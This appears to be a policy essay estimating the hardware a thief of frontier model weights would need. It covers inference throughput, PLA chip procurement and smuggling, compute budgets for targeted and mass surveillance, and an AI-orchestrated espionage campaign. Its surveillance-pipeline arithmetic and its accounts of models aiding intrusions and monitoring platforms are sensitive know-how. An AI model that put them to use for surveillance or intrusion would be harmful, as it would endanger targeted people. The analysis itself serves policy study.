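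The H100 and the H200 show why memory matters so much. They have the same processor, but the H200 has more and faster memory, so a single H200 server can hold R1 at 8 bits, while a single H100 server can't. At 50 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives a total of 74 input and output tokens per second per chip. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982, or 13 times as many, though with different software arrangements. At each chip's peak, when users wait longer, the figures are 1,376 and 2,965. The H200 then processes only about twice as many tokens, so an operator who can tolerate the wait loses much less by having older chips.

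Huawei's systems can also do this work. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a test in which 18 servers with Ascend 910C chips ran a DeepSeek model and generated 345,000 tokens per second, with each user receiving 20 tokens per second.

| Chips | Size of the system | Model | Output tokens per second, per eight chips | Output tokens per day, per eight chips |
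|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 18 servers for writing | V3 and R1 | 14,800 | 1.28 billion |
| Nvidia H100 | 12 servers in all | DeepSeek | 22,300 | 1.93 billion |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 18 servers | DeepSeek | 19,200 | 1.66 billion |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2 chips | V3.2 at 4 bits | 22,500 | 1.95 billion |

The table shows that a Chinese operator could run a model of V3's size at a similar rate without Nvidia chips. It does not show that Huawei's chip is better than the H800, because the Huawei figure is a maximum from a test and DeepSeek's is an average over a working day. Huawei's hardware has since improved. According to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, a SemiAnalysis article by Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), DeepSeek has served part of the traffic for V4, its model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Huawei chips since the day the model was released. The article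 does not give a throughput figure for V4 on those chips.

At the top of the range, StorageReview reported an industry benchmark in which 288 GB300-generation chips processed 2.49 million tokens per second with R1, or about 69,000 for every eight chips. Large groups of new chips still have an advantage, especially when users want fast replies. In tests by SemiAnalysis, chips in a rack that closely links 72 of them delivered 86 percent more tokens than similar chips in ordinary eight-chip servers when each user received 73 tokens per second, and 270 percent more when each received 126. The smaller servers' two- to fourfold disadvantage is much smaller than Lambda's result suggests. Even one server with eight Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, can reach more than 30,000 tokens per second on R1, according to Nvidia's *How to get best performance on DeepSeek-R1 in TensorRT-LLM*.

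*Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) warns that throughput figures often describe workloads with almost nothing in common. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that A.X K2, a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, processed 20,300 tokens per second on a single B200 server. But each request had about 120,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so only about 170 of those 20,300 tokens were newly generated. The larger figure may still be the relevant one for a spy service that wants short answers from long documents.

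The same problem affects the best measurements of K3. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens per second per chip on coding-agent work, or about 48,700 per server, with each user getting 50 tokens per second. That total includes input, much of which coding agents send repeatedly. The server writes about 490 tokens per second if 1% of the total is output, and about 2,400 if 5% is. Both rates are much higher than Lambda's 149.

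Software accounts for part of these differences, and a thief might struggle with it. When DeepSeek released V4, AMD's MI355X chip at first produced only one or two tokens per second per user. Shan and colleagues found that AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times faster in 26 days without changing the hardware. For more than a week, Nvidia's own serving program, at its default settings, corrupted V4's calculations without crashing. People running a stolen model have to find such faults without the help that users of an open-weight model can give each other.

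### A range for models of unknown size

The sizes of the leading closed models are secret, so outsiders can't calculate a stolen model's throughput exactly. K3 is a reasonable basis for an estimate because it scored close to the closed models of mid-2026 on many of the tests in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, though similar scores don't prove similar size.

The table gives a rough range for how many reports one server could finish per day, at one million output tokens each. It assumes that throughput is inversely proportional to the number of parameters used per token, and that a thief's efficiency would fall between that of Lambda's two-server test and that of DeepSeek's service, counting reading servers in both cases. The model in the last row is hypothetical and nearly four times as demanding as K3.

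| Parameters used per token | At Lambda's efficiency | At DeepSeek's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 37 billion (V3) | 36 | 740 |
| 104 billion (Kimi K3) | 13 | 260 |
| 400 billion (hypothetical) | 3 | 69 |

The proportional rule is crude, because a model's total size and the length of its inputs also affect throughput. The right-hand column is probably too low for current chips, since DeepSeek used H800s. Within these limits, how efficiently the thief runs the model changes the result about twentyfold, while the model's size changes it about elevenfold.

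With ten servers and a model like K3, a thief would get between 130 and 2,600 reports a day, while the team of ten reviewers can check 80. Only the hypothetical model at Lambda's efficiency would produce fewer reports than the team can check, at about 34 a day from ten servers. This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that each report takes a million tokens. If each task took 100 million, ten servers running a model like K3 would finish between one and 26 a day, and the same ten people would probably want more chips.

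## Getting a few chips: Chinese military orders and smuggling

A thief needs servers to produce any of this output. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, stored at 8 bits, needs three servers with eight H200s each, or 24 chips. If export controls could reliably keep a government from getting 24 chips, they would stop even the low-volume uses. China is the best test case because it is the main target of the controls and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), do a surprising amount of their buying in public.

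### What the army asked for

PLA units publish requests for proposals, which describe what a unit wants to buy and invite suppliers to bid. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have read thousands of the ones about AI. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) reported hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Units that wanted American computing power most often just asked to buy the chips.

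In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which the United States does not allow China to import. It wanted them for modeling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics (presumably how objects appear on radar and heat sensors) with two Chinese language models. The models have 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, so at 16 bits they take up about 0.2 terabytes together. Sixteen H100s fill two servers and have 1.28 terabytes of memory, about six times what the laboratory needed just to load both models. The two servers could also have held DeepSeek's V3 at 8 bits, but K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes even in its 4-bit version and would have needed a third server.

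In July 2025, the PLA requested a server with H20s, weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. The stated purpose was to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which McFaul and Bresnick thought could be useful for modeling weapons, among many other things.

The PLA was already placing small orders like these before the controls existed. CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) examined 24 public contracts that PLA units and state-owned defense companies awarded in 2020, and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all American designs. That many chips would fill about twelve servers today, although the chips of 2020 were far less capable and some could not run a language model.

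McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot estimate from the documents how many American chips the PLA uses. Many of the notices require domestic technology. The PLA presumably doesn't advertise its most secret purchases, so the published requests may leave out much of what it buys, but they may also include many that no supplier filled.

### From a request to a delivery

WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 through 2025 for its report *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). More than 540 of the records name a specific chip model. Nvidia's A100 appears most often, in 177 records, and the H100 appears in 58. A request for chips doesn't prove that they were delivered, and WireScreen also found failed tenders and shortages among suppliers. John Costello, who wrote the report,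 concluded that export controls had raised the cost of buying chips at every stage without cutting off the supply.

An award is better evidence than a request, because Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fill the order before they announce a winner. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes an October 2026 award in which Northwestern Polytechnical University chose a local company to supply two H200s for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). The university does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on a US trade blacklist since 2001. However, as *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out, the record doesn't confirm that the cards arrived or where they came from.

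C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for such purchases across many institutions. Its brief *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that Chinese universities and research institutes procured at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million and enough to fill seven servers, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The count may include chips that had not yet been bought, since one of the brief's four examples is a tender that no supplier had yet won. In a fuller report in September, however, C4ADS (2026) argued that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that documents and trade data mention explicitly.

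None of these purchases includes 24 H200s in one place, but rentals come closer. In January 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each, at about 441,000 yuan ($62,000) per contract. In April, according to Baptista, a university institute paid 375,000 yuan ($53,000) for computing services that required at least 24 A100s. If those were the 80-gigabyte version, they could together hold K3.1 Pro at 4 bits with half a terabyte to spare.

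At the prices Northwestern Polytechnical agreed to, 24 H200s would cost about $1.5 million to buy, not counting the rest of the servers. Renting three servers for seven months would cost about $186,000, assuming that each of the university's contracts covered one server full time. An intelligence service could easily afford either.

The best evidence of actual deliveries comes from American courts. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, which tracks computing power, reports that the plea deal in a Texas case indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China, enough for 222 servers. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which a Florida company posing as a real estate business exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand. Neither case shows that the PLA got the chips. But Epoch AI notes that reselling export-controlled chips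 is not illegal in China, so a seller there would have no legal reason to refuse to sell to the army.

### How many chips reach China

The military's orders are tiny compared with the smuggling trade that supplies them. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald estimated the size of that trade in two studies for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), they guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would reach China that year. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), their median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

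Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power for AI. Its 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The unit measures calculating speed, so one newer chip can count as several H100s. Epoch AI put the physical number of chips at 466,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents.

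These estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based part of its model on the CNAS method, which multiplies the number of dealers by the volume each one sells. If reporters in Shenzhen misjudged the number of dealers, all three estimates would be off in the same direction.

A small fleet needs so few chips that the errors hardly matter. Epoch AI also added up the specific allegations in indictments and news reports, and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About 90% of that comes from two cases. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion in servers to a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm whose data centers seem to hold far fewer chips than it imported. Even if both allegations are entirely wrong, the remaining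 cases come to about 28,000 H100-equivalents, and K3.1 Pro at 8 bits needs 40 H100s.

A Chinese agency might not need smuggled chips, because Nvidia has sold many to China legally. It sold almost $18 billion worth of H20s there before the United States restricted them in April 2025, the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s by Epoch AI's count. In August 2026, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 licensed H200s. Their licenses apparently allow up to 100,000 each, most of which must stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips by mid-November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), but it hadn't taken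 back the ones already delivered.

The licensing rules require safeguards against use by blacklisted organizations and the military. But one copy of K3.1 Pro would occupy only about one in 400 of the H200s ByteDance received in those weeks. If the Chinese government asked the company to lend it three servers, an American inspector would struggle to notice.

### Success at tens or hundreds of chips a year

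In their 2023 paper, Fist and Grunewald also wrote that enforcement should ideally keep the number of AI chips smuggled into China far below what a single AI laboratory needs, "on the order of tens or hundreds per year". They guessed that smuggling in 2023 was at or not far above that level, but their median estimate for 2024 is more than a hundred times higher. The table shows how many servers the smuggled chips would fill if better enforcement met this goal, and how many copies of K3.1 Pro they could run at 8 bits, assuming all the chips are H200s.

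| Chips smuggled in a year | Full eight-chip servers | Running copies |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 1 |
| 90 ("tens") | 11 | 3 |
| 900 ("hundreds") | 112 | 37 |
| 140,000 (CNAS median for 2024) | 17,500 | 5,833 |

If the year's supply were at the top of the "tens", a single agency that bought all of it could run three copies. At the top of the "hundreds", a dozen agencies could run three copies each. Chips last for years, so an agency that kept buying would have more every year. A level of smuggling that the paper counts as success would easily supply a team of ten that reviews 80 reports a day.

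This is reasonable given the paper's aim, which was to stop China from training leading models. A few hundred chips are close to useless for that. The paper is less convincing when it claims that such a limit would also significantly hinder China's ability to deploy those models. It names two dangers, biological and chemical weapons research and autonomous cyberattacks, and either might need only a few servers.

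The same focus on large quantities shaped the inspection scheme that Fist and Grunewald proposed. Officials would keep a register of exported chips and check a random sample to see whether the owners still had them. If smugglers have taken N chips out of a total of S, the number of inspections needed to find at least one gap with probability p is

inspections = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 chips are missing from a register of a million, 229 inspections give a 90 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only 24 are missing, the same formula shows that a 90 percent chance requires about 96,000 inspections, or nearly one chip in ten. The largest program the paper costed could do 30,000 inspections a year. The paper also suggested exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips, the number in one server, as long as they remained a small part of the market.

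Automatic checks on every chip could do better. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress had not passed by late November 2026, would require tracking the location of exported chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. If every chip had to report regularly, 24 missing chips would be as easy to spot as 10,000. Officials would know the chips were missing, but not necessarily where they were, and would still have to recover them. A rule for new exports would also do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that are probably already in China.

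### Does China's army need Nvidia?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China does not need them to build its military. Nvidia has billions of dollars in sales at stake, but his claim has some basis. Armies have good reasons to avoid hardware from a likely opponent, and the domestic-technology requirements in CSET's documents suggest that the PLA is trying to do so.

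McFaul and Bresnick replied that PLA units still ask for Nvidia's chips. They added that the PLA also depends on American-designed chips indirectly. It orders systems for intelligence work and other purposes that are built on language models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and many of these models were trained on such chips. To their knowledge, private companies, not the government, develop China's best models, so controls that slow these companies should also slow the PLA.

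Huang and CSET can both be right, because Huang is talking about the chips that run the army's systems and CSET's reply is largely about the chips companies use for training. The PLA could run a DeepSeek model entirely on Huawei servers, although DeepSeek might never have produced the model without Nvidia. The requests for H100s don't show whether the army needs them, since people often ask for the best product when another would do.

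A thief gets a model that somebody else has already trained, so the indirect dependence that CSET describes disappears for that model. If Huang is right that the army can do without American hardware, it can also run the stolen model without it. Huawei's servers have run DeepSeek's models at rates close to those of Nvidia's older chips, although adapting an unfamiliar model to those servers could take skilled engineers weeks or months. Anyone who defends chip sales with Huang's claim has little reason to expect chip controls to contain a theft.

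Nvidia has also argued that the quantities are too small. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the procurement documents mention. This is a fair response to concerns that the PLA is training frontier models on a few servers. It doesn't address the risk that the PLA might run a stolen copy of K3.1 Pro, because a hundred thousand chips is about 4,000 times as many as one running copy requires.

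### Buyers who might fail

Banned chips are unusually easy to buy in China. Smugglers have already brought them into the country, whereas other governments have to arrange the import themselves. Reselling the chips there is legal, and WireScreen counted 374 firms in the military's supply network alone.

A sanctioned state with money can smuggle in chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. That is about 1,000 servers. A poor or isolated state may lack trading companies that can pass as ordinary customers, and engineers who can keep the servers running without the manufacturer's support. These gaps are probably a bigger obstacle than the $1.5 million price of 24 chips. I would not count on them to stop North Korea,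 which built its nuclear program partly by smuggling, as Fist and Grunewald note.

 

A small group can make fewer attempts to smuggle chips than a government can. In the Florida case, agents stopped a second shipment of 50 H200s, enough for two copies of K3.1 Pro. A government that loses a shipment can try another dealer, but a criminal gang or terrorist cell might lose its savings and its only contact. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about 25 percent of diverted chips, with a range from 10 to 80 percent. Even if they stopped 80 percent of attempts, a buyer who made ten independent attempts would have an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 20 percent for a buyer who made only one. Real attempts are not fully independent, since one arrest can expose a whole network, but being able to try again is still a large advantage.

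Hiding the machines is easier than getting them. A server with eight H200s draws roughly ten kilowatts at full load, so three such servers need about as much power as a small commercial building. They would be conspicuous in an apartment but not in an office or a workshop.

A group that rents computers abroad doesn't have to import anything. At Northwestern Polytechnical's rates, three H200 servers with a total of 24 chips cost about $27,000 a month, which many criminal groups could afford. A rental that small is also far below the threshold in the US rule on remote access. But renting is a serious risk for a group with a stolen model, because it has to put the weights on a stranger's machine and leave a trail of payments, and the provider may cooperate with American investigators.

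A Chinese agency can avoid most of this risk by renting chips in China. WireScreen describes a contract worth 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) under which the PLA's logistics force buys computing time from a Chinese company. The chips stay in a commercial data center, so there is no military shipment to intercept.

Foreign providers may also be less independent than they look. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. Investigating such arrangements can take so long that someone who needed three servers for a month would finish well before the company was blacklisted. The United States put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on November 23, 2026, about two years after investigators began looking into the company, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *On the day Jensen Huang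 returned to Nvidia as CEO* (2026).

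## Intelligence analysis: a few targets or a whole population

McFaul and Bresnick report that in August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a system built on a DeepSeek model to translate, extract key information, answer questions, write documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Most of these are tasks an intelligence analyst does at a desk. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concluded in November 2026 that British agencies probably use AI for similar jobs, including translation, summaries and profiling.

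The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, looked for more such requests and found dozens over six months that named DeepSeek's models (Cheung and Lau, 2025, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*). That is not many for a site that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. Reuters could not verify all the tenders (Taipei Times, 2025).

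Some Chinese institutions doubt that the tool is much use. Researchers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy thought R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles. They considered V3 more suitable but worse at reasoning, and found that it sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. They also called V3 more compact, although both models have 671 billion parameters. Defense institutes complained of uneven response times and of tests too small to prove much. These objections apply mainly to using the model in battle, because an analyst at a desk can wait a minute for an answer and doesn't need the model to fit in a drone.

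*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, quotes Chinese military and civilian researchers who wrote in 2024 that language models made up too many facts for direct use on open-source intelligence, meaning intelligence from public material. The same researchers had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Meta model for that purpose. At 16 bits, the model takes up 26 gigabytes, so it fits on one chip. Frontier models have improved a great deal since then, but an analyst still has to check what they write.

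The number of servers these jobs need depends on how much the model has to read. In targeted analysis, the model reads a great deal about a few people an intelligence service has already chosen. Bulk analysis covers a whole population, with some material on each person, often to identify targets.

### Five hundred people, read closely

Take a model like Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion parameters per token. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's service, a server running it could read about 990 million tokens of new text a day, or write about 455 million. These are DeepSeek's rates for V3 and R1, 32,200 and 14,800 tokens per second, reduced in proportion to the model's size. So

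servers = tokens read per day / 990 million + tokens written per day / 455 million

Suppose a service follows 500 people and collects 20,000 tokens of new material on each of them every day. That is 15,000 words of messages, emails, transcribed calls and files, a deliberately high assumption. The model reads all of it ten times, with a different question each time, and writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning and notes per person. In total it reads 100 million tokens a day and writes 25 million:

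100/990 + 25/455 ≈ 0.16 servers

K3 can't run on a sixth of a server, so a better guide is Lambda's test on two B200 servers, which had the same ratio of four tokens read for each one written. At 25.7 million output tokens a day, those two servers would just keep up with the 500 people. Ten servers could follow about 2,600 people at Lambda's efficiency or 32,000 at DeepSeek's, which is probably enough to cover the government, general staff and main weapons companies of most countries.

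Efficiency changes this result about twelvefold, and the amount of reasoning could matter even more. If the model wrote a million tokens about each person every day, the work would take 1.2 servers at DeepSeek's efficiency and 39 at Lambda's. But a service with 39 servers could arrange them in larger groups, which would bring its efficiency much closer to DeepSeek's.

Reading a stolen archive is a separate, one-time job. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who abused its Claude models, describes a Russian espionage operation that used AI to extract and organize hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Much of such an archive is likely to be pictures and attachments. If 300 gigabytes contained 15 gigabytes of plain text, that would be 3.75 billion tokens at roughly four bytes per token. One server could read them once in about four days at DeepSeek's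 efficiency, while Lambda's two servers would need more than a month. An intelligence service that already knew which mailboxes mattered could start with those.

### A hundred million people, read once

For the bulk case, suppose 100 million people each send 1,500 words of messages a day, or 2,000 tokens. (A ten-minute phone call at 150 words a minute, transcribed by speech-recognition software, is the same length.) The model reads everything once and writes 100 tokens per person, enough for a score and a line of explanation. It therefore reads 200 billion tokens and writes 10 billion a day, which takes 224 servers, or almost 1,800 chips.

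This is well beyond a small fleet, but it takes less hardware than one might expect for mass surveillance. The same quick reading of 1.4 billion people, roughly the population of China, would take about 3,100 servers with 25,000 chips in total. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, so this would use little more than 1 percent of them. Heim and Huang's example of a use that a chip shortage could hold back is therefore too broad, because a shortage would hardly prevent a Chinese government from skimming everyone's messages if it cared enough to do so.

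Giving all 100 million people the same close reading as the 500 targets would take about 31,200 servers, or 250,000 chips.

Analyzing surveillance footage takes even more computation. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of having a model monitor America's 100 million surveillance cameras. At one frame every ten seconds and 1,000 tokens per frame, the model would process 864 trillion tokens a day. At 10 cents per million tokens, the price of a fairly good open-weight model, that would cost about $30 billion a year.

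Patel's figure falls between two rough estimates based on prices given by Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union. Analyzing 68,000 photos with Google's Gemini would have cost $1.68, which implies about $8 billion a year for the number of frames in Patel's estimate. Streaming video to such a model costs about 10 cents an hour, which implies $88 billion a year.

| Task | Tokens read per day | Tokens written per day | Servers |
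|---|---|---|---|
| 500 targets, read closely | 100 million | 25 million | 0.16 to 2 |
| Messages of 100 million people, read once | 200 billion | 10 billion | 224 |
| 100 million people, read as closely as the targets | 20 trillion | 5 trillion | 31,200 |
| 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds | 864 trillion | Almost none | 873,000 |

The last row assumes that a model of K3's size processes every frame, which would take about seven million chips, more than three times China's estimated total. A model with 4 billion parameters would need about a twenty-sixth as many. Processing one frame a minute instead of one every ten seconds would divide the number of chips by six.

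For messages, the number of servers needed depends most on how closely the model reads them, which can change the number 140-fold. Using a model of V3's size instead of K3's would reduce it less than threefold. The number of servers is also proportional to the size of the population.

All these figures will fall with time. Dwarkesh Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to drop tenfold each year. Part of that drop comes from smaller models that can do the same work, which would help a thief with old chips as much as anyone, and part comes from better chips, which the thief may not be able to buy.

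### Screening in stages

A sensible intelligence service would search for names and keywords first, have a small model read the results, and pass only the most promising cases to its best model. The line between targeted and bulk analysis is then hard to draw, because the service has searched everyone's data even though its best model closely reads only a few people's.

Suppose a small model with 4 billion parameters skims the messages of the 100 million people. It needs a twenty-sixth of K3's compute, so this takes about nine servers. The small model passes one person in a thousand to the strong model, which reads all the material on those 100,000 people as closely as it reads the 500 targets. That takes another 31 servers, for a total of about 40 instead of 31,200.

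The size of the fleet depends mostly on how many people the small model passes on. The fleet grows to about 320 servers if the model passes on one person in a hundred, and shrinks to 12 if it passes on one in ten thousand. A stricter screen needs fewer chips but misses more of the people the service is looking for.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on a related task, using language models to identify which anonymous accounts belong to the same person. In one test they split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later half and tried to match the halves. A program turned a summary of each half into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compared the embeddings with simple arithmetic and picked the 15 most similar candidates out of 10,000 for each user. A strong model chose among those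 15. In about 20 percent of cases the right candidate was not among them, so the strong model could not choose it.

The strong model still helped a great deal. In another test, the researchers tried to match LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 accounts on the technology forum Hacker News. For each profile, the embeddings produced a shortlist of 100 accounts, a cheap model chose one or none, and the more expensive GPT-5.2 checked only the chosen match. With the system set so that 99 percent of its answers were right, it found 45.1 percent of the true matches, compared with 4.4 percent for embeddings alone.

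Its performance also fell surprisingly slowly as the pool grew. With 90 percent of its answers correct, it found 68 percent of matches among 1,000 accounts and 55 percent among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues projected 27 percent for a pool of 100 million, though this extrapolates far beyond their data. The users they studied were probably easier to identify than most, because they had once publicly linked their own accounts.

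The researchers also tried an AI agent that searched the web for the person behind an account. It correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users, at $1 to $4 each. At that rate, investigating 500 targets would cost at most $2,000, but investigating 100 million people would cost $100 million to $400 million.

Suppose the small model in the surveillance example also loses 20 percent, and the service wants 10,000 of the 100 million people. Suppose too that the strong model correctly flags 90 percent of the wanted people it reads about and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others.

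| | Strong model reads everyone | Small model screens first |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 31,200 | 40 |
| Wanted people found, out of 10,000 | 9,000 | 7,200 |
| People wrongly accused | 1,000,000 | 920 |

Screening misses 1,800 of the people the service wanted to find, but it reduces the number of servers needed by more than 99 percent. It also removes nearly all the false accusations, because the strong model reviews far fewer innocent people. This estimate is too favorable because it assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. If the small model flags an innocent joke, the large one may flag it too.

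A small model used for screening is also most likely to miss people who write carefully and say little, and a spy service may want those people most. The service can accept such a screen when looking for careless protesters, but would be unwise to rely on it to find a foreign agent.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have caught

The public cases are closer to the first calculation than the second. According to Anthropic, an intelligence unit for religious affairs in China shrank from many teams of analysts to one office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong and the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan. If "thousands" means 5,000 and each investigation takes a million output tokens, the office would need one to 13 servers running a model like K3.

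Anthropic also found an Iranian actor that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, close to the 500 targets in the calculation. A separate Iranian organization claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, or about 18 a day. It used Claude to help analyze 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition accounts. At 50 tokens per tweet, the tweets come to less than eight million tokens, which a server running K3 at DeepSeek's efficiency could read in 11 minutes.

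In some cases the model's quality mattered much more than the amount of text it produced. An operator working for Chinese interests, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to write to people in Syria in the local dialect and tried to recruit them as informants on Uyghur fighters. Claude translated the replies as they arrived. The operator had used separate tools to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, and used Claude to look for people who were under financial stress or separated from their families. Even a busy recruiter needs only a tiny share of a server for such conversations.

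The case from Mali is the most troubling for anyone who relies on chip controls to prevent mass surveillance. A consultant, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to help design and write a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and can produce a dossier on any phone number. The platform itself runs on local models in the customer's building, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

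A strong model can thus make bulk surveillance possible by writing the software, without reading any of the bulk data itself. Writing software for a single client is a low-volume use, and a thief could do it with one running copy. Similarly, users whom OpenAI banned had typically asked ChatGPT to help design monitoring tools or write promotional material for such tools, but not to carry out the monitoring. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes another group of accounts, probably from China, whose users wanted help designing social media monitoring systems.

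These companies see only what people do on their own services, and Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so the reported cases don't show how common such use is. A government that surveils its population with its own models would not appear among them.

The surveillance cases are still good evidence that this work does not require the very best model, since none of them involved Anthropic's strongest models (Sabin, 2026, *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*). Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Sabin that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but not fundamentally changing whom governments target.

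A thief might therefore gain less here than the small number of servers suggests. With its own copy of the weights, an intelligence service would mainly gain secrecy and a model that doesn't refuse requests. Claude refused some of the worst requests, including help with covert interrogation, and every one of these customers sent its plans to an American company that eventually noticed.

### Data, reviewers and false leads

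A model can read only what somebody has collected. A government that controls its telephone companies can access much of its own population's traffic, as Mali's did. Encryption hides the content of some messages, but the Malian platform flagged people who used encryption or VPNs, and that alone may make them suspects. An intelligence service that wants data on another country's population has to steal it or buy it. Breaking into 500 mailboxes may be easier than breaking into 100 million, so lack of access pushes foreign intelligence toward targeted work, however many chips the service has.

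People then have to follow up on the model's results. If these raise one question a day about one in ten targets, a service that follows 500 people has 50 questions to check, which takes seven analysts at an hour per question. In the bulk example, running the strong model on everyone wrongly flags a million people, and clearing them at an hour each would take 125,000 investigators an eight-hour day. The screened version produces 8,120 leads, true and false, which would take 1,015 people about a day.

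False leads are a different problem in targeted work, because a rival can plant them. Chinese military researchers quoted by Haver worry that foreign services will use AI to produce fake technical documents and mislead their analysts. Haver adds that models trained to follow Communist Party ideology might make Chinese intelligence less objective. A stolen American model would not have that bias, but it could still mistake a good forgery for a real document. Having the model read the forgery ten times would not help much, so the service would do better to get a second source.

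There is some evidence that chips are scarce in domestic surveillance. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* identifies a lack of computing infrastructure and energy in many parts of China as a bottleneck for AI in government services. The police still rely heavily on manpower, and Cheung and Lau found that the police used DeepSeek mostly for basic tasks such as drafting documents. That may change as the pilot projects grow. A police force that is willing to question innocent people does not need to check every lead, so it can use more model output than a careful intelligence service can. The supply of chips may well be what limits such a force's use of AI.

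## Cyber operations: Anthropic's 2025 espionage case and the Mythos tests

In September 2025, Anthropic caught a group using its Claude model to break into computer systems for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude through accounts on Anthropic's own service, which ran on Anthropic's chips, and had not stolen the model's weights.

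### Thirty targets and a few operators

The group went after about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made the main later decisions: whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and an operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

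At the midpoints of these ranges, the model worked for 19 to 25 minutes for each minute of human work. One operator could therefore supervise about 20 intrusions at once, and two people on duty could cover all 30 targets. This count excludes the people who built the system and the other teams that seem to have taken over some of the networks afterwards.

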